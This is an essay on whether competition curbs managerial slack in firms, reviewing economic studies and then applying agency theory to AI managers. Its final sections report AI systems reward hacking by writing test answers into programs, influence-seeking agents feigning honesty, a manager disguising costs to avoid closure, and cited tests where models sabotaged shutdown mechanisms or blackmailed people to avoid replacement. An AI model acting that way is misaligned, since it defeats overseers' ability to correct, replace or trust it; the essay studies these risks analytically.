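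Suppose the owner of an outdated paint factory could sell the site and equipment today for $10 million. Her manager likes running the factory and keeps it open, though it loses $1.5 million a year. After five years the bank refuses to lend any more and the factory closes, leaving the owner with $2.5 million, $7.5 million less than if she had sold at the start. Someone counting closures would record that the market had removed a badly run firm, as it should, but would miss the owner's loss.

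Jensen thought that boards of directors should step in sooner than they generally did. In a passage quoted by ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, he complained that internal controls "react too late, and they take too long to effect major change".

Jensen argued that takeovers and mergers had been more effective. Between 1895 and 1904, mergers in the United States combined more than 1,800 firms into 157, and the merged firms closed many of their marginal plants. In the 35,000 mergers and acquisitions from 1976 to 1990, selling shareholders received on average 41 per cent more than the market price. Jensen put their total gain at $750 billion in 1992 dollars. Not all of this need have come from eliminating waste, since buyers may have overpaid or hoped to raise prices. New laws and court decisions in the late 1980s made takeovers harder, so disciplining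 firms depended more on boards and, when boards failed, on customers.

### One bit of feedback

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that exit might be valuable even though it is slow. People inside a firm plan using forecasts, budgets and measures such as the number of daily users, which let them correct mistakes within days. But these measures are proxies, and a firm can improve all of them while heading in the wrong direction. Bankruptcy is a much slower check, but it doesn't depend on the firm's internal assessments. Branwen describes this as two levels of learning, a fast inner level that may be badly misguided and a slow outer level that corrects it.

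The outer level is slow because it yields so little information. Branwen asks the reader to imagine running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over the years its staff make millions or billions of decisions about whom to hire, what to advertise and where to rent, and at the end they get one bit of information about all of them. If the firm fails, the cause might have been the wrong accountant, too little research or a new regulation, and no one can tell which from the bankruptcy alone. Learning which decisions tend to go with survival would require comparing many firms.

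Branwen illustrates the two levels with a system that DeepMind researchers trained to play capture the flag in a video game. Thirty agents learned within each match from points for things like capturing flags. These points gave frequent feedback, but an agent could score many and still lose. So after each set of matches, the researchers judged the agents on whether they had won, and replaced the worse ones with slightly altered copies of the better ones.

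Firms differ and some fail, but they lack the copying step, because a company that opens a new division can't give it an exact copy of whatever made the old one successful. Branwen points out that large differences in efficiency between firms last for years, and that no company has filled the economy with its own descendants. Alchian thought that imitation did for firms what heredity does for animals, but he also noticed that imitators often copy badly and that some do better than the original by accident. Branwen's argument suggests that such copying is too inaccurate for improvements to build up as they do in living things or in software, though failure may still keep firms from getting much worse.

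This slow check, which Branwen calls unbiased, tests only whether a firm can pay its bills. The cash-hoarding factory in Dutta and Radner's model passes easily, although its payouts are worth half what they could be. So does the factory that saves $1.8 million a year by dumping waste in the river. A government can also stop the check from working at all by rescuing failing firms.

### How fast an industry improves

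The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe biological evolution, shows how much selection of this kind can achieve. In words, the average of some trait changes for two reasons: individuals with more of the trait may be more likely to survive or reproduce, and the trait itself may change from one period to the next in those that do. In symbols,

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

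For a firm, z is the trait and w is the chance of surviving the year. A bar and E both mean an average over all firms, and Δ means a change over the year. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if firms with more of the trait survive more often. The last term is negative if survivors tend to lose the trait.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 paint factories, 500 of them efficient. Each year 4 per cent of the efficient factories and 10 per cent of the others fail, so 480 efficient factories and 450 others survive the first year. New factories replace the 70 that closed and copy survivors at random, so the same proportion of them are efficient. The efficient share rises from 50 per cent to 480/930, or 51.6 per cent. To get this from the equation, let z be 1 for an efficient factory and 0 for any other. Average survival is 0.93 and the covariance is 0.015. No factory has changed its habits, so the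 last term is zero, and the share rises by 0.015/0.93, or 1.6 percentage points.

If a can of paint costs $10 to make in an efficient factory and $14 in the others, the average cost falls by about six cents in the first year. At these failure rates, the share of factories that are efficient would take 34 years to reach 90 per cent. Efficient factories also close, and they account for 20 of the 70 closures in the first year.

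The same arithmetic shows that an owner learns little about her firm's efficiency from its survival. If she starts out thinking her factory is as likely to be efficient as not, and it survives the year, she should raise her probability that it is efficient from 50 to 51.6 per cent.

Now suppose that some efficient factories become inefficient, for example because managers retire or good habits lapse. If this happens to 15 of the 480 efficient survivors, just over 3 per cent, then 465 of the 930 survivors are efficient and the share is back at 50 per cent. The last term of the equation is now −0.015, which exactly cancels the covariance, so the 70 closures have only offset the decline among the survivors.

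The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Efficient share after one year | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with no decay | 51.6% | 100% |
| Both failure rates are half as high | 50.8% | 100% |
| Half of new factories are efficient, whoever survives | 51.5% | 71% |
| 1% of efficient survivors decay each year | 51.1% | 84% |
| 3.125% decay each year | 50.0% | 50% |
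| 6.25% decay each year | 48.4% | 0% |

If generous lenders halved the failure rates, the efficient share would end up the same, but it would then take 71 years to reach 90 per cent. Poor copying makes almost no difference in the first year, when new factories are only 7 per cent of the total, but it keeps the efficient share from ever rising much above 70 per cent. Decay lowers the efficient share most. If one efficient factory in sixteen becomes inefficient each year, efficient factories eventually disappear, even though they fail less than half as often as the others.

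How well exit works as a filter therefore depends on how much more often badly run firms fail than good ones, how accurately new firms copy the good ones, and how quickly good firms decay. Studies of real industries can estimate the difference in failure rates. Copying and decay might be quite different in firms run by software, since people can copy a program exactly, including its faults.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful traits. If half the factories dump their waste in the river, and the money they save cuts their failure rate from 10 per cent to 4, their share of surviving factories also rises to 51.6 per cent in a year.

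## What studies of firms run by people found

Firms with more rivals tend to produce more from the same workers, machines and materials. Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, lists studies since the 1980s that found this pattern across industries, in several countries and after changes in trade policy. Most of them measure total factor productivity, which is a firm's output relative to all its inputs combined.

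The pattern alone doesn't show whether competition reduces agency losses. An unusually efficient paint factory may drive out its rivals and end up with little competition, which makes competition look less useful than it is. Closing wasteful factories can have the opposite effect, because it raises average efficiency even if no manager behaves differently. To show that competition changes how managers behave, a researcher has to rule out both possibilities, ideally by finding an event that changed competition and little else.

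### Evidence from company accounts

In *Competition and Corporate Performance* (1996), Stephen Nickell analysed about 670 British companies. He measured competition by the number of a company's competitors and by its rents, roughly its profit beyond a normal return on capital. Companies with more competitors or lower rents raised their productivity significantly faster. Nickell thought the earlier evidence was weak and claimed only some support for the common belief that competition improves performance. He also wondered whether competition makes individual firms more efficient, or whether many kinds of firm try and only the best survive. His result may not show that competition reduces slack, because removing slack raises productivity once, whereas he found faster growth, which could also come from new products and methods.

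Dryden, Nickell and Nicolitsas (1996), in *What Makes Firms Perform Well?*, looked at other sources of pressure on managers. Companies that spent a larger share of their cash flow on interest had faster productivity growth afterwards, as did companies with a dominant outside shareholder from the financial sector. They found some evidence that either could substitute for competition. If so, competition helps an owner most when no lender or large investor is already monitoring her manager.

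Jagannathan and Srinivasan (2000), in *Does Product Market Competition Reduce Agency Costs?*, looked for slack indirectly by studying how firms use their cash. If a paint maker with few strong rivals has an unexpectedly good year, its manager may keep the cash, reduce the firm's debts and take on projects that earn little. Debt would then tend to fall after good returns, and poor returns would tend to follow low debt. Where competition is strong, the first link should be weaker and the second should disappear or reverse. Data on 165 American firms, each with a single line of business, supported these predictions. But the researchers did not observe waste directly, and a manager acting in the owners' interests might also repay debt after a good year.

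A much larger study used Russia's sudden liberalisation in 1992. Brown and Earle (2000), in *Competition And Firm Performance*, followed 14,961 enterprises, which accounted for 75 per cent of industrial employment, until 1998. Competition from imports, from other Russian firms and for local workers greatly raised productivity, though the effect of domestic rivals appeared only gradually. Russian enterprises were also changing owners and losing their old suppliers in these years, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from competition.

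### Managers who no longer feared a takeover

Between 1985 and 1991, American states passed 30 business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers harder. A typical law made the buyer of a large stake wait several years before merging with the company. If the laws made managers less afraid of a takeover, researchers could study how that changed managers' behavior and whether competition disciplined them instead.

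Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used the laws this way in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). A company can be incorporated in one state and run factories in another, so they could compare neighbouring factories whose parent companies came under different laws. After a law passed, the companies it covered paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Their productivity and profitability fell. These results suggest that managers were avoiding trouble more than trying to expand their companies.

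Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, then compared industries. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does Corporate Governance Matter?*, a 2007 draft of their work tracked 10,960 companies from 1976 to 1995. They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of an industry's firms. The index is 0.25 for an industry with four equal-sized firms (4 × 0.25²) and 0.05 for one with twenty.

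Giroud and Mueller found that after the laws reduced the threat of takeover, operating performance fell significantly in less competitive industries but not in competitive ones. Looking for the source of the loss, they found that wages, overheads and input costs also rose only in the less competitive industries. These results are hard to reconcile with Jensen and Meckling's view that competition for customers gives owners no extra protection, which implies that managers with less fear of a takeover would slacken about equally in every industry.

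Both studies assume that the laws changed how safe managers were from takeovers. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry questioned this in 2018 in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*. Many companies already had their own takeover defences, some states had passed other kinds of anti-takeover law, and court decisions determined how much protection any of these gave. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws that covered them. When Karpoff and Wittry took these facts into account, the results of nine earlier studies that relied on such laws changed substantially. Managers may well prefer a quiet life, but the passage of a business combination law is a poor guide to when they became safer from takeovers.

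Alimov separately objects that the laws changed the threat of takeover but nothing comparable changed the amount of competition, so the industries Giroud and Mueller compared could differ in many other ways. An industry may have become concentrated because a few efficient firms outgrew the rest. Researchers also often calculate concentration only from firms in Compustat, a database of mainly listed companies, and so miss unlisted rivals.

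### Sudden competition from abroad

Changes in foreign trade can avoid this problem, because a single firm rarely causes them. For example, iron ore mines near the Great Lakes had faced no foreign competition in selling to the region's steelmakers for nearly a century. Then the steel market slumped in the early 1980s, and Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price.

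James Schmitz's *What Determines Productivity?* (2005) examines how the American and Canadian iron ore industries responded to foreign competition. Output per worker had changed little in a decade, then doubled within a few years. Most of the improvement came from changes in work practices. The mines relaxed rules on which workers could do which jobs, employed fewer people and kept their machines running for more of the day. In an earlier comparison of several countries, Schmitz and José Galdón-Sánchez found large gains where mines were in danger of closing and little gain where they were not. Backus cites a similar case in the American cement industry, where plants renegotiated work rules after imports surged in the 1980s.

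Neither the closure of bad mines alone nor a technology that happened to arrive that year easily explains a doubling of output per worker. But much of the slack consisted of jobs and rules that workers valued, so managers shirking at the owners' expense cannot account for all of it. Few competitive industries face a threat as severe as the one these mines faced. The owners may have ended up poorer than before because they had to lower their prices, though probably less poor than if the mines had not changed.

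Alimov's own study measures what owners gained. The 1989 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States removed tariffs, and competition increased more in American industries where tariffs had been higher. Alimov looked at how the buyer's share price moved around the announcement of each of more than 2,000 acquisitions by American firms between 1983 and 1997. When a manager buys another company for his own prestige, he usually pays too much, and his firm's share price falls.

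Acquisitions improved more, by this measure, at firms that lost more tariff protection. The improvement was greater at firms with higher agency costs before the agreement, as one would expect if competition disciplined managers. Managers who faced more foreign competition were also more likely to lose their jobs after a bad acquisition, so competition can put a manager's job at risk even if the firm never comes close to bankruptcy. However, share prices reflect what investors expected of a deal, which may differ from how it turned out. The agreement also opened Canada to American firms, so new opportunities may explain some of the better acquisitions.

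Competition can also change how owners pay managers, though models differ in the direction they predict. Cuñat and Guadalupe (2005), in *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?*, studied this using the pound's sudden rise in 1996, which was between 21 and 25 per cent depending on the dates chosen. Foreign goods became cheaper in Britain and British goods more expensive abroad, which put more pressure on industries that traded a lot. Cuñat and Guadalupe compared how closely pay followed profit before and after the rise, using accounts from 22,183 manufacturing firms, most of them small and unlisted.

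Over the whole period, £1 million of extra profit raised the pay of a firm's highest-paid director by only about £100. After the pound rose, the extra pay per £1 million of profit increased by about £330 more in an industry with average exports than in one with none. The difference was similar but smaller for directors in general, and there was no clear difference for ordinary workers. The direction of these results agrees with Raith's prediction that owners strengthen incentives when competition intensifies.

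The amounts are so small, though, that they seem unlikely to change anyone's behaviour. The median firm made £29,000 a year. At these rates, if it doubled its profit, its top director would get about £10 more than he would have without the change. These are averages, so some firms could have strong bonuses and many could have none.

Cuñat and Guadalupe also checked whether firms rewarded directors for doing better than rivals, as the yardstick models recommend. They found only a little of this for the highest-paid directors, and it may have weakened after 1996. Owners may also use the comparison to decide whom to dismiss. An earlier study by Mark DeFond and Chul Park found that turnover among chief executives was higher in competitive industries, and that dismissals there depended more on relative performance.

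The study has two main weaknesses. A stronger pound increases competition, but it also takes customers away from exporters, and closer links between pay and profit do not prove that directors worked harder. Also, only a quarter of the firms had records on top directors from both before and after the change, though the result held when Cuñat and Guadalupe used those firms alone.

### Hospitals that the government keeps open

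Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen studied English public hospitals in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015). These hospitals have no shareholders, and the government decides which of them close, so if competition improves them, fear of bankruptcy is unlikely to be the main reason.

One study estimated the effect of competition on hospitals by using differences in their number that came from politics rather than from how well they were run. Governments avoid closing hospitals where they expect a close election, so politically marginal areas keep more of them. Interviewers scored the hospitals' management practices. The study estimated that one more rival nearby raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and its survival rate for heart attacks by almost 10 per cent.

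The hospitals could still attract or lose patients, and their managers could build or damage a career. Either may be enough for rivalry to have an effect. Patients gained too, making this one of the few cases where competition benefited people whose gains don't appear in the firm's accounts. The study's weak point is its assumption about elections, because a government that protects hospitals in marginal areas might also favour them in other ways. The researchers could only partly check for this.

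### Better plants or fewer bad ones

Economists have had their best chance to separate the effects of incentives from those of selection by studying ready-mix concrete. Concrete starts to harden once a truck is loaded, so plants compete only with others nearby, and one country contains hundreds of separate markets for almost the same product. Researchers can also measure output in cubic yards rather than dollars. A firm with few rivals can charge more, so measuring its output in dollars would make it look more productive than it is.

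In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Chad Syverson found that productivity varied less among American plants in denser markets. He explained this with a model in which less efficient plants leave the market. He said competition might also make existing plants more efficient, but left it to others to measure the relative size of the two effects.

Backus studied that question using about 7,400 plant records from the censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992, covering roughly 300 local markets. His main measure of competition was the number of plants per square mile. Because a very good plant may discourage others from opening nearby, he used only the differences in density that came from demand, as shown by building permits and local spending on roads. When density rose by one standard deviation, plants produced about 4 per cent more from the same inputs.

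He then looked for selection in three ways. One was to see whether customers moved to better plants. A market's productivity, weighted by output, equals the simple average across plants plus a term that is positive when better plants are larger:

p = ω̄ + Σ(s − s̄)(ω − ω̄),

where ω is a plant's productivity, s its share of the market's output, and a bar marks an average across the market's plants. Suppose two plants have productivities of 1.0 and 1.2, and the better one has 60 per cent of the market. The simple average is 1.10, the second term is 0.02, and weighted productivity is 1.12. If rivalry drove customers away from weak plants, the second term would be larger in crowded markets. Backus found almost no difference. The models that predict stronger selection under competition depend on this movement of customers, so the result counts against them.

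Plants might still close more selectively in crowded markets, so Backus also modelled the decision to close. In his model, owners learn how productive a plant is by running it, then decide whether to keep it open without knowing how productive it will be next time. Suppose two plants, one in a crowded market and one in a sparse market, were equally productive in 1987 once the effect of competition is subtracted, and both stayed open. If plants in the crowded market tend to do better in 1992, their closure rules cannot be the reason, because owners applied those rules before they knew the later results. The difference therefore comes from incentives, or at least from something that happens inside plants. By this method, incentives accounted for 3.4 points of the 4 per cent gain and selection for 0.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

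This calculation assumes that owners cannot change a plant's underlying quality, for example by investing in research. Backus calls his assumptions very strong, though conventional, and his last test does not need most of them. Closing bad plants removes the bottom of the range but does not improve the top, so selection alone should leave the best plants in crowded markets no better than the best plants elsewhere. The gain was about as large near the top as near the bottom, so selection could have contributed but could not have produced this result by itself.

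About a third of plants in this industry disappeared between one census and the next, or roughly 8 per cent a year, and other researchers had found that less productive plants close more often. Backus did not find that this selection was stronger in more competitive markets. One possible reason is that good performance does not last, and Winter argued that selection has little effect when firms' behaviour does not persist. Backus's estimates imply that a plant keeps about 77 per cent of its productivity advantage from one year to the next, which leaves roughly a quarter after five years.

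Backus found that plants in denser markets specialised more in concrete and used more hours of management and other non-production work per hour of production work. They did not appear to be simply running closer to full capacity. He suggests that managers who can compare themselves with neighbours may find it easier to tell which workers are slacking, as in the model of Nalebuff and Stiglitz. But a separate survey of management practices did not support any particular explanation.

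Backus found no sign of the fall in effort that Schmidt's model allows at high levels of competition, since the effect was about as large in markets with ten or more plants. But the evidence comes mostly from comparing places. When Backus followed the same plants over time, he got a similar estimate, but it was so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero. He also had to leave out about a third of plants, mostly small ones, because the census had estimated part of their data, as he explains in a supplement to the paper.

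### When a cartel collapses

*The Impact of Cartels on Productivity* (Imahie, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) helps with the problem of comparing places. Japan allows small concrete firms to form cooperatives that fix prices and share out orders, and these cartels sometimes collapse. The study followed plants in Hokkaido from 1993 to 2004 and compared eight markets where a cartel collapsed with 25 where none did.

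Plant productivity rose by 14 to 19 per cent after a collapse, depending on the method. Plants that had been less productive than their neighbours improved more and cut more jobs. Exit rates rose too, but no more for weak plants than for strong ones. The table lists the sources of the gain alongside those in Backus's study.

| Source of the gain in a market's productivity | American markets, one standard deviation more competition (Backus) | Japanese markets after a cartel collapsed (Imahie and colleagues) |
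|---|---|---|
| Changes inside plants | 3.4% | 10% to 14% |
| Customers moving to better plants | 0.3% | −4% to 2% |
| Weak plants closing | 0.3% | about 0 |
| Total | 4.0% | 6% to 15% |

The Japanese market figures are imprecise because they come from only eight cartel collapses, five of them in the same year. Most are not statistically significant. The plant-level gain shrinks to between 6 and 9 per cent when Imahie and colleagues allow for how fully plants used their capacity. They warn against relying on these smaller figures, because a plant that becomes more productive will also seem to use more of its capacity. Productivity did not clearly fall when cartels formed, but only three markets were available for comparison, so a real fall could have gone unnoticed.

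These results count against the view that competition works mainly by closing bad firms, at least in the concrete industry. It is less clear that they concern agency costs, because the Japanese plants had 11 employees on average and many of their owners may have been on site every day. An owner who runs her own plant can also avoid hard work, but the lost profit is her own. Baggs and de Bettignies address this point with a Canadian survey of employers and their workers that covers competition, pay contracts and effort. They report that the data agree with their model, in which competition increases effort only where owner and manager are different people. However, employers' own reports are a rough measure of the competition they face.

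Higher productivity also does not mean that owners were better off. Many of Hokkaido's cooperatives rebuilt their cartels after a collapse, and the cartels have been stable since the late 2000s. Competition had reduced waste in their plants, but the owners presumably found high prices with some waste more profitable than low prices without it.

### When customers want worse conduct

All the studies so far treat better performance as something customers or owners want and managers fail to deliver. But customers sometimes want a firm to do something that harms others. For example, a driver whose car pollutes too much would like the garage to pass it on the emissions test anyway.

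In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 garages and other testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Limits on what stations could charge made this worse, because stations that couldn't compete by lowering prices could offer easier tests instead. New stations seemed to use leniency to win their first customers.

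A lenient station may have no agency problem, like the paint factory that dumps its waste. The inspector does what the owner wants, the owner keeps the customer, and the driver is happy, but the people who breathe the exhaust are harmed. The evidence comes from comparing stations, not from an experiment, and a high pass rate does not prove that any one test was dishonest. But differences between the cars would not easily explain why customers whose cars failed were more likely to leave when they had another station to go to.

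Credit ratings raise the same problem on a larger scale. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business, and regulators hoped more competition would improve it. A third agency, Fitch, then gained a substantial market share. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

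This evidence is more disputed. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that also differed in other ways. When Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang controlled for unobserved differences between industries in 2015, they found no link between Fitch's share and higher ratings. Rating agencies also have a reputation with investors to protect, whereas testing stations have no such reputation with the people downwind of them. If Becker and Milbourn are right, that reputation was not valuable enough to keep ratings accurate once borrowers had more choice of agency.

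### What changed and what stayed the same

The better studies compare firms before and after competition increased, or compare places where competition differed for reasons unrelated to how the firms were run. They can show that people who run firms respond to rivals, and roughly how much, but they provide less evidence about why. A mine manager in 1983 might have feared for his job, his reputation or the town he lived in, and any of these fears would have pushed him to renegotiate the work rules.

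Which of these motives was at work may not matter much for human managers, since most people have all of them to some degree, but it matters a great deal for an AI manager that might have none. These studies could not compare managers who minded losing their jobs with managers who were indifferent, because the firms could hire only people. They also could not test the effect of faster decisions, because all the managers made decisions at a human pace, and improvements in these industries took months or years to appear.

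The emissions result probably depends less on the manager's fears, because a station becomes lenient if whoever runs it wants to keep customers. Firms' exit from the market does not depend on the manager's wishes, but it accounted for less than a tenth of the effect of competition in the American concrete industry.

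## Whether the economics of agency carries over to AI managers

Economists' models of agency assume that managers find work tiring, want money and fear losing their jobs. In 2019 and 2020 an economist and several writers on AI risk argued, mostly in blog posts, about whether those models are useful for understanding AI agents. The argument began with a prediction that AI agents would fail the people they work for in ways those people could not easily see.

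### Proxies and influence

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts from the difference between goals people can measure quickly and goals they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country, because nobody can quickly measure whether he judged correctly. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap in how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, since it can search through far more strategies than people can.

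The measurable goal for companies is profit. Christiano thinks companies would go from serving customers to making most of their money by manipulating them, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but advisers would manipulate them into believing their money was having the effects they wanted.

His other worry concerns agents that seek influence for its own sake. Training favors agents that perform well, and an agent that seeks influence has a reason to perform well because people give more work to agents that do. Such agents could come to dominate an economy "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". Suppressing them requires knowing more than they do. For example, if an owner gives more responsibility to agents that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence.

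The first prediction has partly come true, on a small scale. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks, such as writing the answers to a test directly into a program. But the report describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent, which makes it weaker evidence for agents with a settled plan to gain influence.

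### Hanson's reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that nothing in the large literature on agency supports the prediction of such a disaster. He thought it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Suppose a human manager creates $1 million of value and agency problems cost the owner $200,000. If an AI manager creates $10 million and the loss grows in proportion, to $2 million, the owner is still far better off. Hanson read Christiano as predicting that the loss would outgrow the gain.

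Hanson added that economists typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse on average by choosing cleverer advisers. He thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who believed AI agents were radically different.

His own list of what makes agency harder, which does not include intelligence, is a good place to look for differences between human and AI managers. Owners have more trouble when information and actions are hidden both from them and from other agents, when results are noisy, when either side is impatient or dislikes risk, when agents are hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. He also lists principals who can threaten more extreme outcomes, though in Schmidt's model a manager with more to lose works harder.

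Some of these conditions might favour an owner who uses AI, and others might hurt her. An AI agent need not dislike risk, and in the basic bonus formula an agent with r = 0 can bear the full incentive, b* = 1, at no extra cost. But the agent is hard to replace if only one supplier has a model good enough for the job. Copies of one model may also coordinate more easily than a works manager and a sales director. Hanson's claim that cleverer agents are no more trouble holds only if everything else stays equal, and it may not.

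Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, used child monarchs to illustrate the danger that clever agents pose to weak principals. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, and the main administrator of Ayutthaya deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argued that business agents behave moderately because institutions or rivals punish them when they go too far. A commenter objected that advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too, so the examples would support the claim about weak principals only if children lost their thrones more often than adults.

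Hanson also said that economists had models in which a perfectly rational agent works for a principal with limited rationality, and that these models did not show huge extra rents. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, asked him which models he meant. Hanson sent a link to a general search for papers on principals and agents, and later a narrower search and three papers. Dai replied that in all three papers the principal was either perfectly rational or no less rational than the agent.

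### What the models leave out

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and asked several specialists in contract theory. They found only two papers. Economists have more often studied the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. So although nobody has found cleverer agents to be a worse problem, hardly anyone has studied the question.

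Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents. He said it did not, because ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich and therefore a powerful competitor to people. Suppose human wealth is 100 before AI, and total wealth afterwards is 1,000, of which AI systems control 600. People are four times as rich as before but control only 40 per cent of the total, and could lose even their absolute gains in a conflict.

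Christiano had already responded to Hanson's post along similar lines. As Hanson recalled in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Christiano denied that he was describing an agency problem and said he was worried about the redistribution of wealth. This baffled Hanson, who had thought Christiano's post was entirely about agency failure. Carlier and Davidson considered Hanson's reading reasonable, given how Christiano had written the post. Christiano's clarification matters for the effects of competition because rents measure what an agent gains from the relationship, but not what it later does with those gains or what happens to people who were never its principal.

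Another gap is that the models nearly always assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example in which someone rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking that it can do so only by capturing carbon. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that also works but would kill everyone, the principal is unknowingly rewarding it for using that reaction. Economists have not shown that this can't happen. Garrett said they have had little reason to write about the problem because it follows so directly from the assumptions.

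Carlier and Davidson's broadest objection was that agency models are brittle, since small changes in the assumptions can change the result. Hanson answered that people make this complaint about economic theory all the time and could make it about theory in any field. He also said he had claimed only that the burden of proof lay with those who think AI is different, not that economists had strong evidence against high rents.

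He is right that the complaint doesn't justify ignoring theory altogether. It is a stronger objection to predictions about competition, because Scharfstein reversed Hart's result by changing only the manager's preferences. An owner who hires a person can guess most of those preferences. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who doesn't even know whether the AI wants to help or hurt them.

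Hidden information carries over to AI much more easily than motives do. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) treats agency theory and the law of agency as robust frameworks for AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) explain where the hidden information comes from when one AI agent supervises others. Each supervised agent works from text that the supervisor hasn't read. Nobody can easily interpret the billions of numbers that determine the agent's behaviour, and its explanation of a decision may not match the reasoning that produced it.

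An agent can even fail its principal without wanting anything. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers personal AI agents that recommend purchases, and treats each one simply as a function from what it knows about the user to a recommendation. It defines "adversarial delegation" as the case where

E[p(r) | high wealth] > E[p(r) | low wealth],

meaning that the recommended item r costs more on average when the user is rich, though the user never asked for this. The user loses money because of private information that she handed over herself, and no assumption about the agent's intentions is necessary.

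### An AI manager in a competitive market

The four channels through which competition might protect an owner depend on different things, so some may work for an AI manager even if others fail.

**Fear of closure** depends most on the manager's motives. In the simplified version of Schmidt's model, the probability that the firm achieves low costs is p = (D + lB)/2k, where D is the owner's gain from low costs, l is the chance that high costs close the firm, and B is what keeping the job is worth to the manager. For a person, k measures how quickly effort becomes burdensome. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that designers can choose an AI agent's reward function so that it does not shirk. For an AI manager, k is therefore better understood as how strongly its learned goals pull it away from the owner's. The bonus becomes any reward that the AI responds to, such as computing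 time, which Carlier and Davidson suggest.

If an AI manager does not care whether the firm survives, B = 0 and the formula becomes p = D/2k. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before, with k = 100. The owner's gain is her expected return from the manager's effort after paying the bonus.

| Market | Probability of low costs, B = 40 | Probability of low costs, B = 0 | Owner's gain, B = 40 | Owner's gain, B = 0 |
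|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 0.30 | 0.30 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Moderate rivalry | 0.38 | 0.28 | $14,400 | $7,800 |
| Intense rivalry | 0.25 | 0.13 | $6,300 | $1,700 |

In a monopoly, the owner loses nothing from the manager's indifference to closure, because the firm was never going to close. Under moderate rivalry, she loses almost half her gain. Effort now falls throughout as rivalry increases, from 0.30 to 0.28 to 0.13, instead of rising at first, because rivalry affects the manager only by reducing what low costs are worth to the owner.

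She can also replace the model or have it retrained, and neither requires the AI to fear anything. Suppose retraining would halve k. With B = 0, this doubles her gain, so retraining is worth up to $9,000 to her in the monopoly, $7,800 under moderate rivalry and $1,700 under intense rivalry. Retraining can make up for the AI's lack of fear, but in this example rivalry also gives her less reason to pay for it.

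Competition among suppliers of AI models might restore some of the pressure, because a supplier is a company with shareholders and employees who fear losing customers. Suppose a supplier earns $50,000 a year from each of 2,000 factories, and its model has a flaw that costs each factory $20,000 a year. Fixing the flaw would cost the supplier $10 million once and save the factories $40 million a year. A supplier that looks only at next year's revenue will fix the flaw if it otherwise expects to lose more than 200 customers. It may lose none if the factories' owners can't see the flaw, or if every rival's model has it too. A supplier also has reason to improve whatever its customers measure when they choose a model, which raises the problem of proxies again.

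**An agent that values its own continuation** would have B greater than zero. The formula would then predict more effort at no cost to the owner, but only because it assumes that the manager must do the job well to keep it. Suppose the manager can disguise high costs, and that under intense rivalry this cuts the chance of closure from 0.6 to 0.3. With B = 40, a manager whose costs turn out high would gain up to $12,000 from disguising them. If the owner knows this and sets the best bonus she can, the probability of low costs falls from 0.25 to 0.19. She may also learn too late that she should have closed the firm, like the owner of the kind of outdated factory Jensen describes.

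Some evidence suggests that AI agents behave worse when someone threatens to replace them. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models from several developers acted against their principals after learning they would soon be replaced. The models reliably behaved well only when they faced no such threat and their goals did not conflict with the principal's. If real agents behave this way, an owner who relies on the threat of replacement may provoke the conduct she wants to prevent.

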